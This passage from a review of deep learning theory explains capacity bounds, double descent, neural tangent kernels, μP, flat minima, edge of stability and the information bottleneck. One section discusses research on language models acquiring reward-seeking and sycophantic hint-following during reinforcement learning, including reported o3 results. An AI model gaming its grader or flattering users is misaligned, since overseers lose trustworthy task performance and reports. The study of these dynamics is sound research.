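Nanda and colleagues could explain why their network got new sums right because they had worked out its algorithm. Nobody can yet do that for a large network, so theorists look for general conditions under which a network that fits its training data will also do well on new data. Even a correct theorem of this kind may have conditions that don't hold for the networks people train, or a conclusion too weak to explain how well those networks do. Researchers have changed their minds about generalization mostly because of these problems, and few of the proofs turned out to be wrong.

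### Why large networks should have overfitted

Suppose a learning method picks one function from a list of $M$. The longer the list, the more likely it is that some bad function fits the training examples by luck. Statisticians can limit how much luck matters. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function on the list satisfies

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

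where $n$ is the number of training examples. This is a capacity bound, because $\ln M$ measures how many different functions the method could have chosen.

A network with $d$ weights of 32 bits each can compute at most $2^{32d}$ functions. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound allows a gap of about 15 percentage points between training and test error for a network with 100 weights. For a million weights, it allows about 1,500 points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%. More refined measures of capacity lead to the same conclusion. One of them, Rademacher complexity, measures how closely the available functions can match labels chosen by coin flips, and it is highest when they can match any labels.

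The other classical argument splits the expected squared error on new data into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is the difference between the truth and the average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. A small model has high bias because it can't express the truth, and a large one was supposed to have high variance because it fits the noise in its training data. Textbooks therefore drew test error as a U-shaped function of model size, with the lowest error at an intermediate size.

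Neither formula implies that a huge model must overfit. A bound of 1,500 points is consistent with a gap of zero, and the bias-variance formula doesn't require variance to grow with the number of parameters. People predicted overfitting because they treated a loose upper limit as an estimate and measured complexity by counting parameters.

### Networks that memorize random labels

By the 2010s, large networks were clearly generalizing despite these arguments. One natural explanation was that training, helped by regularization (techniques such as weight decay that discourage complicated solutions), limits a network to a small set of the simpler functions it could represent. Its effective capacity would then be low, and the classical explanation would still hold.

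*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, tested whether networks are confined to simple functions by replacing the labels of the training images with random ones. Because random labels have no relation to the images, a network confined to simple functions should fail to fit them. Standard networks fitted them perfectly on CIFAR-10 with unchanged training settings, and converged quickly once they started to make progress. Test error was 90%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. When the group randomized only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share of random ones.

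The group also trained networks on the true labels without regularization. One network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89% to 86%, still far better than guessing. They concluded that explicit regularization can help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), a review of the field, adds that implicit regularization, such as that from SGD or early stopping, may still matter a great deal.

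The experiment rules out explanations of generalization based only on the architecture, the training method and the number of images. With all three held fixed, the gap between training and test error was small with true labels and 90 points with random ones. A bound that depends only on these three factors must hold in both cases, so it can't guarantee a gap below 90 points in either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the learning algorithm does not have a simple model class, yet generalizes well.

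Networks learn differently from real labels than from random ones. In 2017 Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize exceptions. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels first can help a network learn a later task on new images, because the network picks up properties of the image data. This pretraining can also hurt, because the later layers become too specialized.

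The experiment also doesn't rule out bounds that depend on which function the network learns. Suppose that, before seeing the data, a researcher assigns each function $f$ a probability $P(f)$, with higher values for simpler functions. The bound still holds if $\ln(1/P(f))$ replaces $\ln M$. For a function described by a code of $b$ bits, the researcher can set $P(f) = 2^{-b}$. A function with a 1,000-bit description, learned from 50,000 images, then has a guaranteed gap of at most about 8 percentage points, however many weights the network has. Memorizing 50,000 random labels in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. The bound then exceeds 100%, as it should, because random labels can't be predicted.

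Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy showed in 2017 that bounds from this family, known as PAC-Bayes bounds, can be informative for real networks. For a small network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, they guaranteed an error of at most about 16%, when the measured error was about 3%. Later researchers obtained useful guarantees for much larger models by compressing them. These bounds show that simple solutions generalize, but they don't explain why training finds them. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter constructed examples in which a network generalizes well but no bound based on uniform convergence, the principle behind the capacity bound, can show it.

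The classical theorems still hold, but the claim that networks generalize because they cannot fit noise has been overturned.

### The second descent

In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues proposed that test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows, a pattern they called double descent. The first fall and rise match the textbook account. The error peaks around the size at which the model can just fit every training example, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They demonstrated this for decision trees, small networks and linear models with random features.

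Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. In a simple case, a linear model is fit to 100 training examples, each with $p$ independent random features and a label that contains random noise with variance 1. If $p$ is below 100, the model is the least-squares fit. If $p$ is above 100, many settings of the weights fit the examples exactly, and the model is the one with the smallest weights, which is where gradient descent ends if it starts from zero. The variance of the predictions is $p/(99-p)$ for fewer than 99 features and $100/(p-101)$ for more than 101, so it rises sharply as $p$ approaches 100 from either side.

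| Features | Variance of predictions |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With 100 features, only one setting of the weights fits the data exactly, and those weights usually have to be very large to reproduce the noise. With 1,000, the model can spread the noise thinly over many features, so the noise does little damage to new predictions. The smallest-weight solution also shrinks the true signal, which adds bias, so adding features lowers the total error only if they help describe the target.

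Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same curve in modern networks in 2019. On CIFAR-10, the peak was clearest when they deliberately mislabelled some training images. Test error could also fall, rise and fall again during a single long training run. The peak moves to larger models as the training set grows, so more data can make a model worse. Some translation models trained on 18,000 sentences did worse than models of the same size trained on 4,000.

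Double descent has held up as an observation, but Nakkiran and others later proved that the best amount of regularization removes the peak in test error in some linear models. The discovery was also less new than it looked, since physicists had described the peak in linear models by 1989.

### Counting parameters differently

Alicia Curth, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argued in 2023 that the second descent in Belkin's simpler experiments comes from how he measured complexity. For decision trees, his group first enlarged one tree until it fitted the data, then averaged more and more trees. The graph put both changes on a single axis of total size, although they have different effects. The test error started to fall again at the point where the group switched from enlarging one tree to averaging several. This argument challenges the common view that double descent refutes the trade-off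 between bias and variance.

Curth and colleagues proposed counting effective parameters instead. In many models, the prediction for a new input $x$ is a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$. Their count is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = n \times \text{average over new inputs of } \sum_i s_i(x)^2.$$

A model that always predicts the average label gives each label a weight of $1/n$, so it has one effective parameter, while a model that copies the label of the nearest training example has $n$. In the regression above, the number of effective parameters is 100 times the variance, so the models with 10 and 1,000 features both have about 11, while the one with 110 features has over 1,100. The curves in Curth's study no longer showed a second descent when plotted against this number.

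This is a persuasive answer to the claim that double descent contradicts older statistics. It's less useful for predicting test error, because the count depends on the trained model and the new inputs, so nobody can calculate it from the architecture in advance. In my regression example, the count is equivalent to the variance. The study also left out deep networks, whose predictions are not exact weighted sums of the labels. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar extended the idea to them in 2024 with an approximation.

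In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argued more broadly that a model can be flexible and still be biased toward simple solutions, and that researchers had wrongly treated this combination as peculiar to neural networks. He showed that a polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise and still generalize on structured data, provided that training penalizes high powers more than low ones. He argued that PAC-Bayes bounds already describe such models. He did think that deep networks differ from other models in some ways, above all in their ability to learn their own features.

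The observation of a second descent has held up, but the claim that it refuted statistical theory has not held up well. The second descent discredited only the practice of measuring complexity by the number of parameters.

### A network that becomes a straight line in its weights

The neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018, describes how a network's predictions change during training. If the weights $\theta$ stay close to their starting values $\theta_0$, a linear approximation is accurate:

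$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The network can still be a complicated function of the image $x$. It is linear only in the weights. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input affects the output for another:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x').$$

If the network's output for $x'$ is too low, a step that raises it also raises the output for $x$ in proportion to $K(x,x')$. With squared loss and very small steps, the outputs follow

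$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),$$

up to a constant. If $K$ never changes, this equation has an exact solution, and the trained network makes the same predictions as kernel regression, a method statisticians have understood for decades.

Jacot and colleagues proved that $K$ stays fixed as layer width goes to infinity. In a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons whose summed output is divided by $\sqrt m$, each weight affects the output by only about $1/\sqrt m$. If all the weights move by about $1/\sqrt m$ in helpful directions, the output changes by about $m \times 1/\sqrt m \times 1/\sqrt m = 1$, which is enough to learn. With a million neurons, a weight that started at around 1 moves by only about 0.001, so the network fits its data while the features in its hidden layer barely change.

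Theorists quickly used this to prove that gradient descent reaches zero training loss in wide enough networks, which had been one of the main open questions about training. But in an early proof by Simon Du and colleagues, the required number of neurons grew with the sixth power of the number of training examples, which for CIFAR-10 is more than $10^{28}$. Later proofs required far fewer neurons.

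### What the kernel leaves out

The fixed features are also the theory's main weakness, because networks that do well in practice learn their features. InceptionV1, for example, developed its detectors for curves, wheels and cars during training. In 2018 Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach traced the kernel's lazy training to how the model's output is scaled, not to width as such. In their experiments, image networks trained this way did worse. A year later Sanjeev Arora and colleagues calculated the predictions of an infinitely wide convolutional network exactly. It classified 77% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, an impressive score for a kernel but about six points below an ordinary network of the same design. In 2020 Stanislav Fort and colleagues found that a real network's kernel changes rapidly early in training and becomes much better suited to the task.

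There are also mathematical reasons to expect a gap between kernels and networks. Suppose an input has 1,000 numbers and the right answer is the square of one particular weighted sum of them. A standard kernel that treats all directions alike needs on the order of $1{,}000^2$, or a million, examples, while a network that learns the relevant direction needs on the order of 1,000, up to a logarithmic factor.

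The theory still predicts some things well. The kernel determines which patterns a lazy network learns first, because the error along each of the kernel's eigenvectors shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. By $t=5$, a pattern with $\lambda = 1$ has less than 1% of its error left, while one with $\lambda = 0.01$ has about 95%. Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan used kernel eigenvalues to predict how a kernel method's test error falls as it receives more data. The approximation can also work for a model that already has good features. In 2022 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues tested it on fine-tuning a pretrained language model for 14 tasks, and it often described the training well when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word.

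The theorems about infinitely wide networks hold. The claim that they explain how practical networks generalize now covers only networks whose features hardly change during training, as in some cases of fine-tuning and the early phase of grokking in Kumar's account.

### Infinite width with feature learning

Infinitely wide networks can learn features under a different scaling. If theorists divide the hidden layer's output by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$, each weight affects the network's output by about $1/m$. Then $m$ weights must each move by about 1 to change the output by 1, so the features change substantially however wide the layer is. In 2018 several groups analysed this "mean-field" limit for networks with one hidden layer. In 2020 Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended the approach to deep networks. They proved that, for a broad family of scaling rules, an infinitely wide network either learns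 features or behaves like a kernel, but not both.

They also identified the rule that lets every layer learn as much as possible, called the maximal update parametrization, or μP. It is most useful for setting the learning rate, which usually has to change as models grow. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up inputs from all $m$ neurons in the layer before it. With random starting weights, these inputs partly cancel, so their sum grows like $\sqrt m$, and dividing the starting weights by $\sqrt m$ keeps it steady. Training changes the weights in a coordinated direction, so there is less cancellation and the change in the sum grows like $m$. With Adam, a popular optimizer that moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, the hidden layers' learning rate should therefore be inversely proportional to the width. If a network trains well at 0.0032, one 32 times as wide should use 0.0001 for those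 layers.

In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues used this theory to choose settings for a model with 6.7 billion parameters by tuning one with 40 million. The large model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% of the compute needed to train the large model once. The theory is unusual among theories of training because it gives engineers a number to use, and they soon find out if it is wrong.

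The finding that settings can transfer between widths has held up, but the original explanation for μP's success looks incomplete. In 2024 Katie Everett and colleagues found that other scaling rules can also transfer learning rates between widths if each layer has a suitable rate, and that one of them did better than μP. Atli Kosson and colleagues reported in 2025 that μP's assumption about how updates line up with a layer's inputs holds only briefly at the start of language-model training. After that, they found, updates stay comparable across widths mainly because of weight decay.

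None of this is a full theory of generalization. μP keeps learning stable as a network gets wider, but it doesn't predict which features the network will learn or how well they will work on new data.

### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

The newest theory concerns which habits a language model acquires during reinforcement learning (RL) and whether it carries them into other tasks. In RL, the model writes many answers, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the kinds of answers that get high grades more likely. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had described this process in words as a "behavioral selection model". In this model, a pattern of thought becomes more common if it helps cause its own selection, and patterns that were common before training start with an advantage.

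Biologists have an equation for this. Let $s$ be a trait's score for a given answer, for example 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if not, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the average score changes by

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

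This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how traits change between generations. Suppose 20% of answers are flattering, and a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.95. The flattering share rises to 24%, and this increase of 0.04 equals the covariance. The last term is zero here because a flattering answer stays flattering whichever version of the model writes it. That term can matter for traits inside the model, such as the value of a sparse autoencoder's entry, because training may change how the model represents a concept.

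Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options and a hint from a supposed user, rewarding only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in testing. The sum of the covariances closely matched this change. But the equation is true by definition, and calculating $\omega$ requires the model from after the update, so the match tests the accuracy of the sampling more than any theory of behaviour. Copying a hint that is right half the time also earns more reward than guessing, which may be why the habit spread.

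A theory that makes predictions has to say in advance which answers training will favour. *Physics of RL*, an essay that preceded the December framework, tries this with a toy model of reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to get a high grade instead of just doing the task. If the model does this with probability $p$, and earns $r$ on average when it does and $q$ when it doesn't, its expected reward is $pr + (1-p)q$. Gradient ascent then changes the log-odds of reward-seeking in proportion to

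$$p(1-p)(r-q).$$

If reward-seeking earns 0.3 more but appears in only one answer in a thousand, training reinforces it about 250 times more weakly than it would at $p = 0.5$. Meanwhile, the model improves at the task by ordinary means, so $q$ may reach $r$ before reward-seeking becomes common.

Training in many environments can favor reward-seeking, because a habit of working out what the grader wants could improve with practice in all of them, whereas skills specific to one environment improve mostly through practice there. In simulations, reward-seeking won once there were enough environments, and it needed more of them when it was rarer at the start. *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. It sorts every answer into one of two classes, treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, and adds up the effects of different environments linearly. It also assumes that ordinary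 skills don't make reward-seeking more effective. Readers pointed out that the model includes no downside to reasoning about reward, and that useful skills such as arithmetic also transfer widely.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the group tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. For example, if 10,000 training steps are split across 10 environments, each gets 1,000 steps, but if they are split across 1,000 environments, each gets only 10.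 With 1,000 environments, there is little training for mastering any one of them, but a general strategy can still benefit from all 10,000 steps.

The prediction depends on how well each trait transfers. If ordinary problem-solving transfers as well as reward-seeking, training on more varied environments need not favour reward-seeking. In a good test, researchers would train copies of one model with the same compute on different numbers of environments. Before training, they would measure how common reward-seeking was, how much reward it earned and how well it transferred, and publish the result they expected. Otherwise, they could explain almost any outcome afterwards by adjusting those quantities.

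Existing experiments don't settle the matter. Apollo and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in RL training sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose versions from before and after RL are published. This counts against the claim that RL always produces reward-seeking, but the framework doesn't include that claim. Neither study varied the number of environments while holding compute fixed.

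## Measured correlates of good learning: flat minima and information compression

Some explanations of generalization began with a measurement instead of a theorem. Researchers noticed that a property of trained networks correlated with test error and proposed it as the reason some networks generalize better than others. The two best-known proposals concern the shape of the loss around the final weights and the amount of information each layer keeps about its input.

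### Why a flat valley should help

Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance $d$ in some direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 \lambda d^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction. Sharpness usually means the largest such curvature, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. A move of 0.1 raises the loss by at most about 0.01 if the sharpness is 2, but by as much as 1 if the sharpness is 200. The loss on new data has a slightly different shape from the training loss, so its lowest point may lie a short distance away. If the minimum is sharp, even that short distance could make the network's loss on new data much higher.

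Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, gave another argument, based on description length. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1. If any value in an interval of width 0.25 works equally well, three bits are enough to specify the weight. If the interval is only 0.002 wide, it takes about ten. A flat minimum therefore has a short description, and simple solutions tend to generalize. They built an algorithm that searches for flat minima and tested it on a noisy task where no method can get below 9.27% error. Ten ordinary networks ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that limit, while ten trained with the new algorithm ended at most 0.25 points above it.

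The idea became popular after Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used it to explain why training with large batches gave worse test accuracy. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches containing a tenth of the training set. For a deep network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, test accuracy was 63.1% with small batches and 57.8% with large ones. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the final weights for the largest increase in loss. The same network's sharpness score was about 13 with small batches and 422 with large ones. They proposed that the noise in small batches moves a network out of sharp minima.

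One of their results fits this explanation poorly. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and two other remedies narrowed the accuracy gap, but the minima stayed relatively sharp. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) proposed that the gap arises because large batches give a network too few updates. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 images gives about 195 updates with batches of 256 and only 10 with batches of 5,000. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes experiments in which adjusting the number of updates removed the gap completely. Keskar's correlation was real, but it is weak evidence that sharpness caused the gap.

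### One function, any sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic objection. Take a network with two weights that computes $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$, and one training example with input 1 and target 1. For positive weights the loss is

$$\tfrac12 (w_1 w_2 - 1)^2,$$

so every point $(a, 1/a)$ with positive $a$ is a global minimum. The Hessian there is

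$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/a^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $a^2 + 1/a^2$. As $a$ goes from 1 to 10, the sharpness rises from 2 to about 100. The network still computes exactly the same function, because the second weight cancels the change in the first, so its test error can't change either.

The same trick works in any ReLU network, since multiplying one layer by a constant and dividing the next by it doesn't change the output. Dinh and colleagues showed that several common definitions of sharpness fail because of this. If flatness means the volume of the region with low loss, every minimum is infinitely flat. They could not find a similar problem with one of Keskar's measures, which searches only a random subset of directions.

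Rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. In the example, sharpness has a minimum of 2, reached when the weights are equal. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) describes another way to get extreme flatness. In a two-class problem, if the labeled class's logit exceeds the other's by $z$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$. Its curvature in $z$ is about $e^{-z}$ for large $z$, or $2\times10^{-9}$ at $z = 20$. A network that fits arbitrary labels with very high confidence can therefore lie in an almost perfectly flat region of the loss. Gradient descent did not reach such solutions in the paper's experiments, and under some further assumptions flatness did guarantee generalization on part of the data.

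These examples show that raw curvature alone does not determine how well a network generalizes, but they leave open whether, among networks produced by ordinary training, flatter ones generalize better. Researchers also developed a corrected measure, adaptive sharpness, which changes each weight in proportion to its size. This amounts to multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights involved. In the example, all four entries become 1, and the sharpness is 2 for every $a$.

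### Testing the measures on thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image classifiers. They varied seven settings, including depth, batch size and learning rate, and trained nearly all the networks to about the same loss. For networks that differed in only one setting, they checked whether each measure ranked them in the same order as the gap between training and test error did. A measure scores 1 if the two orders always agree, 0 if they agree no more often than chance, and −1 if they are always reversed.

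| Measure | Average score on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.516 |
| Sharpness bound without that correction | 0.398 |
| Path norm (combines the weights along every path through the network) | 0.311 |
| Number of parameters | −0.154 |
| Bound based on how far each layer can stretch its input | −0.434 |
| True gap with random noise of about two percentage points | 0.487 |

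Of the measures tested, sharpness correlated best with generalization. A version corrected for the size of the weights did better than even the true generalization gap with noise added. Jiang and colleagues warned that a setting such as batch size could affect both a measure and the test error.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. They made about 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures and looked for each measure's worst case. Every measure had at least one pair of settings for which it predicted the wrong direction with every random seed. Most measures predicted the effect of changing the amount of training data well, but did much worse with changes in depth and width. Width was also hard to test, because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference clearly larger than the noise. A measure that fails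 in one case can still be a useful rule of thumb, but if it reliably predicts the wrong direction when depth increases, it is at best an incomplete causal explanation.

Both studies used small image datasets. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on larger tasks, mostly with transformers. The correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative among 56 image transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Among 50 copies of BERT that differed only in random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where their errors ranged from 45% to 95%. The group also measured another team's fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, and found that the flatter versions did consistently worse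 on unfamiliar kinds of image.

Learning rates help explain the CLIP result. In these experiments, higher learning rates generally led to flatter minima. Higher rates often help a network trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning they can damage useful features the model already has. Flatness would then correlate with good performance in training from scratch and with bad performance in fine-tuning, without causing either.

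Other measures have similar problems. In *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained the same image network with two common optimizers. With small training sets, the network's path norm, one such measure, was around 100,000 with one optimizer and 0.1 with the other, although the test error was similar.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revived part of the idea in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* They found that a network that is both flatter and simpler than another usually generalizes better, if one chooses the measures well. Sharpness worked better when they measured it with fairly large changes to the weights instead of the curvature at a single point. Complexity worked more reliably when they measured the network's outputs instead of its weights. Some groups of networks still didn't fit this pattern.

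Flatness correlates with better generalization in some families of networks, especially convolutional networks trained from scratch on small datasets, but the general claim that flatter minima generalize better is false. Flatness may be more informative when combined with a second measure.

### Why training for flatness can still work

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, often improves test accuracy. At each step it finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss as much as possible, calculates the slope there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights:

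$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla F\!\left(\theta + \rho\,\frac{\nabla F(\theta)}{\|\nabla F(\theta)\|}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the size of the change. People often cite SAM's success as evidence for the flat-minima theory.

Cheng and colleagues explain why a quantity can be useful as a training penalty without explaining generalization. A penalty only has to steer a network toward a better function in the setting where it is used, while an explanation has to work across networks trained in many different ways. Weight decay, for example, often improves test accuracy, but the total size of the weights can't explain generalization by itself, because rescaling two layers can change that size without changing the function.

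SAM may also help for a reason other than flatness. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion found in 2022 that SAM works better when it calculates its temporary change to the weights from a small subset of the training examples. If SAM helped only by flattening the overall loss, using all the examples should work at least as well.

### The edge of stability

A quadratic loss shows how learning rate and sharpness are linked. If the loss is $\tfrac12 \lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the sharpness, a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, so $w$ shrinks only if $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20. At a sharpness of 19, each step multiplies $w$ by −0.9 and training converges. At 21, each step multiplies it by −1.1, and after 50 steps $w$ is more than 100 times as large. Textbooks therefore advise choosing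 a learning rate small enough that the sharpness stays below the threshold, which guarantees that the loss falls at every step.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that neural networks don't behave this way. They used full-batch gradient descent, which calculates the slope from all the training data. Sharpness usually rose during training until it reached about $2/\eta$. Training then became unstable but did not diverge. The loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods, while sharpness hovered around the threshold. When they lowered the learning rate partway through, sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new, higher threshold.

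The two-weight network shows how instability can correct itself. Let $r = w_1 w_2 - 1$ be the current error. After one step of gradient descent, the difference $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ becomes

$$(w_1^2 - w_2^2)(1 - \eta^2 r^2).$$

Unequal weights make a minimum sharp, and this formula means that large errors make the weights more equal. For example, with a step size of 0.5, the threshold is 4. Suppose training starts at $w_1 = 2.2$ and $w_2 = 0.46$, next to a minimum with sharpness of about 5. The product $w_1w_2$ swings above and below 1 by growing amounts. Each swing makes the weights more equal, until the valley is flat enough for the swings to die out and training settles at a minimum with sharpness of about 2.9.

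In real networks, the sharpness usually ends just below the threshold, whereas here it ends well below. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function whose sharpness ends close to $2/\eta$ and proved why. For more general losses, Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee traced the correction to the third-order terms of the loss, which the textbook analysis leaves out. As the weights swing across the valley, these terms push them toward flatter regions. *Product-Stability* (2026) proves that, for certain losses, training can converge while the sharpness stays very close to the threshold. The reason sharpness rises at all is less well understood.

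The observation has held for full-batch gradient descent, but the threshold depends on the training method. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that training with small batches usually keeps sharpness below $2/\eta$. Researchers have derived corrected thresholds for other optimizers, with mixed success. In *The Road Taken* (2026), the curvature under AdaGrad, which adapts the step size for each weight, levelled off at 1.4 times the predicted value with a small learning rate and at 21 times with a larger one.

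The edge of stability is a theory of training dynamics and doesn't predict test error. But it does give a reason to distrust correlations between sharpness and generalization, because raising the learning rate also lowers the limit on sharpness.

### Do networks learn by forgetting?

The second proposal concerns information. Mutual information measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a network receives one of eight equally likely inputs. If a layer responds differently to each, its activations $T$ carry three bits about the input $X$. If they only separate the inputs into two equal groups, they carry one bit. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, is the idea that a good representation keeps what it needs to predict the label $Y$ and discards the rest. It minimizes

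$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\beta$ sets how much prediction matters.

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks come close to this ideal by themselves. During training, the layers first gained information about the labels in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the inputs in a much longer compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the random noise in SGD and thought the compression was why deep networks generalize.

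Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, concluded that none of these claims holds in general. They objected mainly to how mutual information had been measured. The original networks used tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, and researchers had estimated mutual information by sorting the activations into bins and counting how many inputs fell into each. An estimate made this way depends on the shape of the function.

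For example, a tanh neuron might receive the eight inputs ±1, ±2, ±3 and ±4, with its outputs sorted into bins of width 0.2. With a weight of 0.2, the positive inputs give outputs of 0.20, 0.38, 0.54 and 0.66, and the negative inputs mirror them. Each output falls in its own bin, so the measured information is three bits. If training raises the weight to 2, every positive input gives at least 0.96 and every negative input at most −0.96. The outputs then fill only two bins, and the measured information drops to one bit. The neuron still gives a different output for each input, so the true information is three bits at both weights. A ReLU neuron maps all the negative inputs to zero but puts each positive input in its own bin at either weight, so its measured information stays at two bits.

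Saxe and colleagues also found that in trained networks, the compression phase appeared with tanh and usually disappeared with ReLU, and that networks could generalize without it. In an updated version of *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, they reproduced the compression with full-batch gradient descent, which has no random noise from batches, so compression does not require that noise. When only part of the input mattered for the task, their networks did compress the irrelevant part, but while fitting the data rather than in a later phase.

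Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv rejected the criticism in public comments on the submission. They argued that Saxe's group had estimated the information badly and that ReLU networks compress too. Some later studies partly supported them. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites two of these. Marylou Gabrié and colleagues found that compression can occur with ReLU, and a later study found both phases in VGG16, a large image classifier.

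Much of the disagreement arises because mutual information is hard to estimate. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that many earlier studies are unreliable even on whether a compression phase exists. The paper works out conditions under which the estimates are reliable for binary networks.

Later evidence has overturned the claims that every deep network goes through a separate compression phase and that SGD noise causes it. Researchers disagree about how often ordinary networks compress their inputs and whether this helps them generalize.

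Researchers now mostly defend the information bottleneck as a training goal. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds it to the training loss of image classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts. The paper cites a theoretical result by Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues that links the bottleneck to generalization. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the same ideas to language model training.

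Compressing the representation can't be enough for good generalization, though. A network that has memorized random labels for ten classes can reduce each training image to its label, which takes only about 3.3 bits, and still do no better than guessing on new images. The information it memorized is in its weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) therefore considers the information in the representation and the weights together. The original theory assumes the function that produces the representation is fixed in advance, but training fits that function to the same examples it compresses.

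## Controlled training experiments: batch normalization, lottery tickets, gradient noise and alignment training

Saxe and colleagues ruled out batch noise as the cause of compression by training networks without it. Other researchers have removed or added a supposed cause during training to see whether the effect changed. These experiments can mislead if the intervention changes more than one thing.

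### Batch normalization and its first explanation

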